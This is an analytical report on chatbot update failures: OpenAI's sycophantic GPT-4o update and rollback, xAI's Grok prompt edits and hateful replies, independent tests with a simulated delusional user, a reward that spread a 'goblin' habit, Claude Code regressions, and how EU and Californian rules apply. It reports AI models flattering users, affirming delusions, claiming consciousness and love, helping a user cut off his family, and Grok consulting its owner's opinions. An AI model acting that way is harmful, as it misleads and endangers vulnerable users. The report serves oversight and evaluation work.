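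GG was one of the updates that Altman had already called too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because rolling back further would have lost the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. As in the original launch decision, OpenAI could measure the gains but had no launch test to measure how much sycophancy it was accepting in return.

Going back one more version might not have solved the problem either. In March, Altman and his colleagues received the emails about ChatGPT's revelations. GG came out only late that month, so at least some of the emails were probably about an earlier model. To find a sound version to restore, OpenAI would have had to test several old versions for sycophancy and compare their other abilities, and it might have found that none was good at everything.

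OpenAI did not explain this trade-off in its public statements. On 29 April it told users that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" and that it was testing further fixes. The restored model may well have been more balanced than HH, the version it replaced, but users could not have learned from the statement that Altman's complaint also covered the restored model.

The consequences are difficult to measure. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The Times does not report which version each person was using, but it describes harm throughout the spring and summer. HH is unlikely to explain most of the cases, because it was available to everyone for only about four days. GG is not proven to have caused them either, because some of these people might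 have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

### Tests after the rollback

Adler asked in the title of his essay whether ChatGPT was actually fixed. In one public check, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked Grok and the restored ChatGPT whether she was a god (CNN, 2025). Grok answered "Nah", while ChatGPT said the idea could be explored in a philosophical or metaphorical sense but that no evidence supported it literally.

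The answer was reasonable, but one answer is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. If a model flattered users in 30% of such conversations, a single question would still get an acceptable answer 70% of the time. Ten independent questions would all get acceptable answers only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). CNN's question was also an easy test, because telling users that they are divine is obvious flattery. Flattery about a business plan or a quarrel with a relative is harder to recognise and more likely to affect what someone does.

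The graded set of personal questions that OpenAI could have used before the launch would have been just as useful afterwards. Comparing GG with HH would have shown whether the rollback had helped, and comparing GG with an older version would have shown whether the rollback had gone far enough.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found in tests that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 gave advice suited to the condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to suggest a crisis hotline. These results suggest that GPT-4o still had weaknesses after the rollback, but they do not show how GG compared with HH.

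### What xAI restored

Restoring Grok's old prompt in February did not preserve its old behaviour. Its answers softened again in April under a prompt that xAI called unchanged, and The Decoder found the same caution in both Grok 2 and Grok 3. The cause may therefore have been something the two models shared, such as the search results or the surrounding software.

The prompt xAI restored in May might itself have been flawed. Fortune reported on 8 July that an update about two months earlier had added an instruction for Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or the media. If the restored prompt already contained that instruction, it could help explain the Holocaust reply. By 21 May, however, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on the Holocaust and South Africa.

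In July xAI could not simply restore a recent version, because within a week it had changed the published prompt, the code behind the bot and the model itself, replacing Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Rerunning the hateful threads to check the repair would not necessarily reveal new faults in Grok 4, two of which soon appeared.

The first, the "MechaHitler" surname that Grok 4 picked up from a web search, resulted from the earlier incident. xAI had deleted the instructions behind the original posts, but people were still writing about the posts. A rollback cannot remove text on other websites, where a chatbot that searches the web can find it.

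The second fault was that Grok 4, when asked for its own view on a contentious subject, sometimes searched for what Musk had said. Asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched Musk's posts on X and cited his position in its reasoning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it did not search for his views when asked about the best type of mango. When users asked whom "one" should support rather than whom Grok supported, it gave a longer answer comparing the arguments.

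The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and then searched for the views of the company or its owner because xAI had made it. Testing Grok on a few political questions could have revealed this behavior, which a review of the prompt text alone would have missed.

xAI responded to both faults by editing the prompts. By 13 July it had added a note saying that the search for its developers' views was not the policy it wanted and that a fix to the model was "in the works". On 15 July it announced further edits, which Willison (2025) traced on GitHub. One told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even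 when asked" to that instruction, perhaps because the first wording had not been enough.

OpenAI replaced its model within two days of patching the prompt, but xAI gave no date for fixing its model. Until xAI fixed it, Grok's behaviour depended on instructions that a later edit could remove or weaken.

The permission to be politically incorrect also returned, but the reported dates differ. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times analysis, says xAI brought it back on 15 July. The study that traced the GitHub history dates a reworded version to 12 July. But on 11 July The Decoder had already reported a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt. These accounts could all be correct, because xAI kept several prompt files, and deleting a line from one did not delete it from the others.

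xAI did not say whether it repeated its tests of hateful threads with that permission in place. In announcing the edits of 15 July, it said it was monitoring Grok and would make further adjustments as needed, so it would again be relying partly on public use to reveal the next fault.

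## Were the promised launch checks built, and have they held?

OpenAI listed its promises on 2 May 2025, a week after the faulty GPT-4o update. xAI made some of its promises after Grok's "white genocide" replies in May and added others in July. Most of the evidence about what the companies did next comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI publishes system cards describing how it tested new models and some routine updates. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without one (Willison, 2025), so outsiders have less evidence about its testing.

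In the table, "not checkable" means that the public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Promise | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: test for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5, not checkable for later updates | Published scores in August 2025, but no sycophancy section in a card of August 2026 |
| OpenAI: improve A/B tests | Kept for GPT-5, not checkable for later updates | The GPT-5 trial measured sycophancy in the replies themselves |
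| OpenAI: treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch | Not checkable | An update shipped in August 2026 with a worse offline result on self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in online experiments |
| OpenAI: give more attention to personal advice | Kept, but late | New tests arrived after GPT-5 had launched |
| OpenAI: offer an opt-in alpha phase in some cases | Not checkable | The promise did not specify which updates would get one |
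| OpenAI: announce subtle updates and their limitations | Partly kept | Public notices, with uneven detail about limitations |
| xAI: publish Grok's system prompts | Partly kept | Published edits, but missing instructions in July 2025 |
| xAI: prevent prompt edits without review | Not checkable | No published description of the control |
| xAI: monitor Grok around the clock | Not checkable | In July 2025 the bot kept answering for hours after staff noticed the fault |
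| xAI: add new pre-release processes | Not checkable | No published description of the processes |

### The sycophancy score

OpenAI published sycophancy results with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests, one offline and one online, that scored the models' answers for sycophancy. The offline test used fixed messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad answer. The online test used a random sample of replies to real users during early A/B tests.

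| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live replies, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | baseline |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | not reported |

The fast version, which replaced GPT-4o as the everyday model, had a 64% lower offline score, close to the fall measured in live traffic. To get the live figure, OpenAI examined what the model had written to users. This was missing from the April review, when the company's A/B test recorded only how users reacted.

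Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT flatters people. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* repeats OpenAI's claim that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Those numbers match the offline test, for which OpenAI chose messages because they could provoke a bad answer. For everyday use, OpenAI gave only the relative change, a 69% fall. That could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

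OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. Adler had warned that a model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the test can detect. The card does not state whether OpenAI used the same method to score the training answers and the final test. If it did, the low scores are weaker evidence than they look, and tests by outsiders matter more.

OpenAI writes in the card that it had adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production", which suggests that the GPT-4o restored by the rollback ran with new instructions rather than its old ones. The company adds that a prompt affects a model's answers less than post-training does, so it used post-training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5.

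### What the score did not cover

GPT-5 had a lower sycophancy score, but it could still mishandle a user who was losing touch with reality. In September 2025 a researcher opened an ordinary ChatGPT session with GPT-5 Instant, the default model, and played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns the model took the name Anima, claimed an emerging consciousness and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) later used the transcript in an experiment, reported in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. Because the researcher had planned for the conversation to escalate, it shows that GPT-5 could behave this way, but not how often it did.

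OpenAI's own tests from the following month support the same conclusion. On 3 October the company updated the default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares that update with the 15 August version on two new tests, one of whether the model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and one of how it replies to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

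| Share of replies within policy | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI did not have these tests when it launched the August version, and ran them on it afterwards. Three months after promising to take personal advice more seriously, it therefore replaced the default model without a developed test for the users most at risk from bad advice. OpenAI partly admitted this at the time, writing in the GPT-5 card that emotional dependency and distress were hard to measure and that it was still working on its evaluations.

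The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. As an extreme example, suppose two equally good versions each fail a random 10% of prompts, and the testers keep only the prompts that the older version failed. The older version would then score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although nothing has improved.

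The October update also raised the hallucination rate from 49% to 52% on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. With that many questions, chance alone would rarely produce a three-point rise. OpenAI had said in May that hallucination could block a launch. Accepting slightly more errors in exchange for safer replies to people in crisis may well have been right, but OpenAI did not explain in the addendum how it weighed the two.

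### What independent researchers found

Nicholls, a psychologist at the City University of New York, tested five models in December 2025 with colleagues there and at King's College London. The team gave each model the Lee transcript, and each treated the earlier replies as its own. The models then answered new messages from Lee, such as one about stopping his psychiatric medication. The researchers also ran most of these messages with only the first 50 turns and with no history, to see how the history affected the answers.

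Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages four of these: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI's nature. The safety score averages four protective behaviours, such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
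|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The two OpenAI models differed greatly, and the difference grew with the length of the conversation. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full transcript, while GPT-5.2 became more protective as the history grew. This result, from a test OpenAI did not design, supports the company's claim of real progress between the two models.

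This experiment tested the original release of GPT-4o, so its results cannot measure the April 2025 update or the March version that OpenAI restored. They do suggest that the underlying weakness predates both. Nicholls and colleagues think later updates probably made GPT-4o more dangerous, since reports of chatbot-related delusions remained infrequent until about a year after its release. If they are right, a rollback could have removed the extra flattery but not GPT-4o's willingness to accept a delusion.

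The raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two did not reliably go together. GPT-4o scored 1.00 for praise and was the least warm of the five models, yet it scored 2.13 for accepting delusions. When Lee proposed stopping his medication, GPT-4o recommended consulting the prescriber but agreed that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation. A test that counted compliments, or looked only for the advice to see a doctor, would have given that reply too good a score.

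The experiment used the API without a system prompt, so it did not reproduce ChatGPT as the public uses it. It also collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and message. But repeats of two combinations gave largely consistent answers, and variation between replies would not easily explain the wide gap between the safest and riskiest models.

Other findings suggest that sycophancy has decreased but persists. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave 11 models, including GPT-5, personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and compared their replies with those of human readers. According to Hindustan Times, the models' replies were nearly 50% more sycophantic.

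The psychiatrist Nina Vasan praised GPT-5's advice on particular conditions but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

In an informal test for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, ChatGPT rejected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even when the reporter claimed to have researched neuroscience. But when she asked it to judge her intelligence from one conversation, it placed her "clearly above average". Five prompts are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the prediction by Shapira and colleagues that rewarding approval changes a model's personal judgements more than its answers about settled facts.

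### The retirement of GPT-4o and the lawsuits

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026. By then, several lawsuits centred on the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted five wrongful-death suits against the company in November 2025, and Digital Trends later reported a total of at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

The claims in these suits are allegations. The Wall Street Journal linked extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of the cases involved other models, and the reported links do not show that a chatbot caused any of them or connect them to a particular update. A person who used ChatGPT throughout that spring could have talked to several versions of GPT-4o.

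After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues measured this kind of decline in GPT-4o. The admission does not settle whether OpenAI was legally responsible for Raine's death.

### Do poor results stop an update?

The clearest public test of OpenAI's promise to block launches came on 6 August 2026, when the company replaced ChatGPT's default models with updated versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, includes tests in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into unsafe replies over a long conversation. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

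| Version | Self-harm, long simulated conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 91.1% |

For Sol, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% in the June version to 9.9%. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model anyway. It explained that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

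This looks partly like April 2025, when encouraging results from live users outweighed a warning from another test. OpenAI had since promised to block launches based on proxy measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". However, the live results in 2025 reflected what users liked, whereas in 2026 the company looked for undesirable replies. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than the May version, and OpenAI published the decline.

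The card does not give the size of the online trial, so it is unclear whether the result was reassuring. A small trial would contain too few conversations about self-harm to reveal a rise in failures, and the same is true of rare signs of psychosis.

The card also shows that a test's form can affect whether it catches a problem. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which grades only the final reply in a fixed conversation, Sol scored 93.4% and the June version 93.7%. A reviewer who relied on that test would have seen no problem. The card's table of contents lists no section on sycophancy, so readers can't use the card to tell whether the August update made ChatGPT more or less inclined to flatter, though OpenAI may still test for this internally.

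The August decision followed a measured decline, so it does not show how OpenAI would treat a small update if the only warning were that experienced testers disliked its tone.

### Notices and volunteer testers

OpenAI now tells users about the kinds of changes it did not announce in April 2025. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model, and the company later added a dated note saying that personalisation, using a reduced set of past chats, was reaching free users. The note lets outsiders see when memory changed. This is useful because information about a user can make a model more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed.

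Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes the release note for a later change of style. OpenAI described the new version as "easier to read, more natural in everyday conversations" and said that a writing tool called canvas would no longer work with it. Users can learn from the note that the style has changed, but not whether the model has become more agreeable. Even a sincere description of intended benefits can miss an important side effect. On the day of the faulty update in 2025, Altman had written that it "improved both intelligence and personality".

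The system cards do more to meet the promise to disclose limitations. The August 2026 card reports weaker results on self-harm, gore and sexual content. But disclosure can come late. OpenAI released the October 2025 update on the 3rd and published the addendum with its test results on the 27th, so people used the new version for more than three weeks before they could read the results.

The opt-in alpha phase is harder to assess because OpenAI said only that it planned to offer one "in some cases". A launch without volunteer testers would therefore not break the promise. The October addendum describes work with mental health experts and automated grading but mentions no volunteer phase.

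### A reward that spread

The safer GPT-5 disappointed some users, who found it colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI had also begun to let customers choose ChatGPT's personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

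Training for one of these personalities, "Nerdy", caused a fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, bookish style also favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but investigators did not consider the increase especially alarming.

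The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of goblin mentions was about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI then compared training answers that used creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

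OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. The company thinks the habit spread partly because the model's own answers were reused. Training rewarded a playful answer that happened to contain a goblin, and similar answers entered the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next model then learned the word as part of normal writing. Flattery could spread the same way, which is another reason to ask what the "fresher data" in the April 2025 update contained.

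OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and staff again noticed mentions of goblins when they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They added a prompt instruction to suppress the mentions, just as OpenAI had edited a prompt in April 2025 to limit a fault that came from training.

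Mentions of goblins are harmless, and nobody would expect them to block a launch, but the same process could spread a harmful habit from an optional setting to every user. The case also shows how a review can miss something that no test measures. OpenAI first counted the words because a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a wider check.

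### What became of xAI's promises

xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts was its easiest to check, and the company has a mixed record of keeping it. The repository did not contain the old instructions that xAI blamed for the July 2025 posts. But three days after that explanation, xAI published the prompt edits it made in response to Grok giving its surname as "MechaHitler" and searching for Musk's opinions.

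On 12 July, Willison relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, which was available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its system prompt. In February, Babuschkin had written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them, but he had since deleted the post. Willison later added that the apparent refusal might have been a display fault. Asking a model for its prompt is therefore a limited way to obtain it, since even an experienced observer could not tell whether the apparent refusal was due to a policy or a bug.

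xAI's other promises concern its internal systems, and it published no details of how the new controls would work. Outsiders can tell that the controls have failed if another unapproved edit reaches the public, but a period without one does not prove that the controls exist.

The experiment by Nicholls and colleagues gives some evidence about Grok's later behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast, released in November 2025, had the highest risk score of the five models and was already risky with no conversation history, scoring 1.65. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, it gave him a procedure for doing so. When he wrote in disconnected phrases typical of severe psychosis, it replied in the same style instead of helping him steady his thoughts.

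In that reply, Grok 4.1 Fast matched a disturbed user's style even though the researchers had given it no system prompt. xAI had blamed the July 2025 posts on an instruction to reflect the tone of the thread, while Bicking thought the model itself was lax. The reply suggests that removing such an instruction would not be enough to stop Grok from adopting a user's tone. It cannot settle the dispute over the July posts, because Grok 4.1 Fast was a later model and faced a different kind of provocation.

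A small change in wording could also reverse Grok's answer. When Lee declared his love without any history, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added the name Anima and a reference to shared discoveries, it replied that it loved him back. A company that tested only the first version would have concluded that Grok passed.

Grok's exaggerated praise of Musk in November 2025 and its sexualised image edits around January 2026 were also serious faults, but they count as update failures only if a change to the model, prompt or software caused them. Praise of the owner can come from a new instruction, from training, or from users who deliberately provoke it. An image tool can produce sexualised pictures without any later update if its developer released it with weak limits.

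### Small changes at another company

Anthropic gave a more detailed explanation of faults in Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes, none of which involved new model weights.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
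| Code meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | The model became forgetful and repetitive |
| Prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The code change resembles xAI's July fault. A bug made Claude Code delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after an idle period, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its previous choices. Reading the system prompt or testing the model alone would not have revealed the bug. The change passed human and automated reviews and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

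Unlike xAI's February and May edits, the prompt instruction went through several weeks of testing at Anthropic, which showed no decline. The company ran broader tests only after users complained. It removed lines from the prompt to see what each contributed, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic concluded that the instruction had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, much as OpenAI had concluded about the combined changes in its April update.

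Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every model affected by a prompt change, to keep testing the effect of individual lines, and to make prompt edits easier to review and audit. It also said that changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will reach users gradually, after a waiting period, and that more employees will use the exact version the public receives. That should make it harder for an internal experiment to hide a fault. These are a company's promises about itself, but an auditor could look for the specific steps they name. The commitment to test every prompt edit covers only Claude Code, not the instructions behind Anthropic's general chatbot.

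## Would any law or code have required a check before these updates?

OpenAI and xAI decided for themselves how to check the 2025 updates, and later which new checks to promise. Four sets of rules come closest to limiting that freedom: the European Union's AI Act, a code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and California's SB 53. Only the relevant DSA duty had begun to apply when the faulty updates shipped. It did not cover ChatGPT, and whether it covered the July change to Grok is debatable.

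| Rule | Applied when the updates shipped? | Applies in October 2026? | April GPT-4o update | July Grok change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: new assessment after a substantial modification | No | No, high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No | No |
| EU code of practice: updated model report | No | Yes, for companies that signed | No then, arguable for a similar update now | No then, and now probably only after release |
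| DSA, Article 34: risk assessment before deploying a critical function | Yes | Yes | No | Arguable |
| SB 53: transparency report | No | Yes | No then, arguable now | No |

### The AI Act's rule on modified systems

The AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's plan for medical devices. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a company must put it through a conformity assessment to show whether it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines such a modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

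Both provisions concern only high-risk systems, because only those systems have an initial conformity assessment to compare a change against and only they are subject to the requirements in question. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in some regulated products. A general chatbot is not on the list, although a company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-4o might have had to comply.

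The rules for high-risk systems are also not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So no law or code would have required a check before either update in 2025, and none would today.

If chatbots did count as high-risk, whether the April update needed a check would depend largely on which wording applied. The Act's definition covers a change as a result of which compliance "is affected". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so under the definition it could have argued that it had no reason to reassess the model until users complained. Under the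 recital's wording, a new reward signal that might make answers less accurate could have been reason enough to reassess the model before release. The recital helps to interpret the Act, but the definition is the binding text.

The recital gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of relevant changes, so the rule covers more than retraining. A change to code that assembles prompts, such as xAI's, could qualify if it affected compliance.

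The Act also exempts some planned changes. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes "pre-determined by the provider" at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, as long as the technical documentation describes them. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, which doesn't fit the GPT-4o update well, because OpenAI's staff retrained the model and chose a version to release. OpenAI might have had a better argument under the definition of substantial modification itself, which already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment. xAI could have used neither route, because it reactivated old instructions by accident.

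One part of the Act did apply to chatbots in April 2025. Since February 2025, it has banned certain practices, including the use of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. A case against OpenAI would have been hard to make because the company had not set out to manipulate anyone. The ban also does not require companies to test updates before release.

### The code of practice

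The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but they required nothing before either update because they were not yet in force. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o well before that deadline. The voluntary code that companies can follow to meet these duties dates from 10 July 2025, three days after the update that broke Grok.

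The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would matter more for a similar update today. The Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires the developer to justify to the EU's AI Office, in a model report, why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. This could happen because the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially", for instance through further post-training.

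The April update was further post-training that changed one of the model's propensities. If a deliberate change to a model requires a new report, the developer must finish both the report and a full assessment of systemic risk before the change reaches the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says companies must follow this process before a significant update. Of the rules, this one comes closest to the check that the April update lacked.

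It is unclear whether flattery counts as a systemic risk under the code. The code names four such risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. GPT-4o distorted some people's beliefs, but as a side effect of pleasing users, and "strategic" does not describe that well.

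Signatories must also look for further risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from hateful content. But a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker chatbots can flatter users and repeat antisemitic phrases, so these failures might not qualify. However, the code treats the number of users as a source of risk, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. A regulator could reasonably argue either position, and OpenAI would have made the first judgement itself.

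For Grok, the code would probably have required a report only after the failure. A company must finish the report before release when it deliberately changes a model, but xAI described an accidental change to the software around the model. A material change in how a company integrates a model into a product can also require a new report, but the company then has a reasonable time after learning of the problem to complete it. The code is less clear about the instructions that xAI edited on purpose in July. It counts versions with different safety measures as versions of a model, so a prompt edit that removes a safeguard might count as a deliberate change to the model.

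Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have 10 days if their model led to a death and 15 if it led to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A later report must analyse the cause, including the inputs behind the harmful output. If a fault like Grok's qualified as a serious incident, the later report would give the AI Office the retrieved posts and threads that outsiders never saw.

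### Grok as part of X

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, and also before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and serious harm to people's well-being. This duty applied to X in July 2025 but did not cover OpenAI's April update, because ChatGPT was not a very large online platform under the DSA at the time.

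Grok's replies are public posts on X, so hateful ones can spread like any other post, and some would break hate speech laws in EU countries. It is less certain that the July code update deployed a functionality, because the bot could already reply to posts and the update gave it no new abilities. The duty also applies only if a critical impact is likely, and xAI says nobody at the company expected one.

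A broader reading avoids both objections by treating the bot itself as the functionality. X would then have had to assess the bot before letting it post, including what could happen if somebody gave it bad instructions. The DSA also requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, so if X had identified this one, it would have needed some control over changes to the bot's instructions. On this reading, X would not have to report every edit to the Commission, but it could be at fault for having no reliable check on edits.

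The European Commission is examining a closely related question. On 26 January 2026, it announced that it would investigate whether X had assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Its main example was sexually explicit images that users had made by manipulating pictures of people, including possible child abuse material. It will also examine whether X met its duty to submit a risk report on Grok's critical functions "prior to their deployment".

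Bellissens (2026) writes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that X "will be required" to produce the report, as though the duty were new. But the Commission presents it as an existing obligation that X may already have broken, which is the reading that matters for earlier changes to Grok.

On the same day, the Commission extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system, which chooses the posts users see. X already had a recommender, so the Commission evidently thinks replacing the technology behind an existing feature can create risks that a platform must assess. This gives some support to the broader reading, though a new recommender is a much bigger change than eleven lines of old instructions. According to Advanced Television (2026), the suspected failures would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 if the Commission proved them, but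 opening the case does not prejudge its outcome.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to cover either update. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an earlier one. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the duty as applying "before, or concurrently with" the release, so developers can inform the public at launch without delaying it. Developers that do not comply face a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces (California Legislature, *SB 53*).

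A retrained GPT-4o might count as "substantially modified" under SB 53, but the law doesn't define the phrase. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many it used for GPT-4o. The accidental change to Grok would not count, at least if xAI is right that the change didn't alter the model itself. SB 53 would plainly have covered Grok 4, the new model that xAI released two days later without a system card.

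Even if the law had applied to the April update, OpenAI could have complied without testing for sycophancy. The report it requires must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to ZwillGen. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, but these concern catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

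That last condition excludes most of the harm a flattering chatbot can do. If an update contributed to serious injuries to 60 users in separate conversations, the total would exceed 50, but the injuries would probably count as 60 separate incidents. The law also limits catastrophic risk to a few scenarios, such as help with weapons or a model that evades its developer's control, and encouraging someone to stop taking medication is not one of them.

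### The attorneys general's letter

A coalition of American state attorneys general addressed sycophancy directly, but in a letter rather than a law. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* dates the letter to 9 December 2025. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday was among the coalition's leaders, and the State of Connecticut's press release lists 13 recipients, including OpenAI and xAI.

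Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports that state attorneys general wanted companies to adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, train their employees, run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" on their models, and have well-documented recall procedures. They also asked companies to warn users and allow outside audits, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*.

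Recalling a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers means rolling it back or shutting it down. OpenAI's rollback restored a version that Altman had called too sycophantic. A recall procedure would have helped more if it had required OpenAI to keep an earlier version that had passed a sycophancy test.

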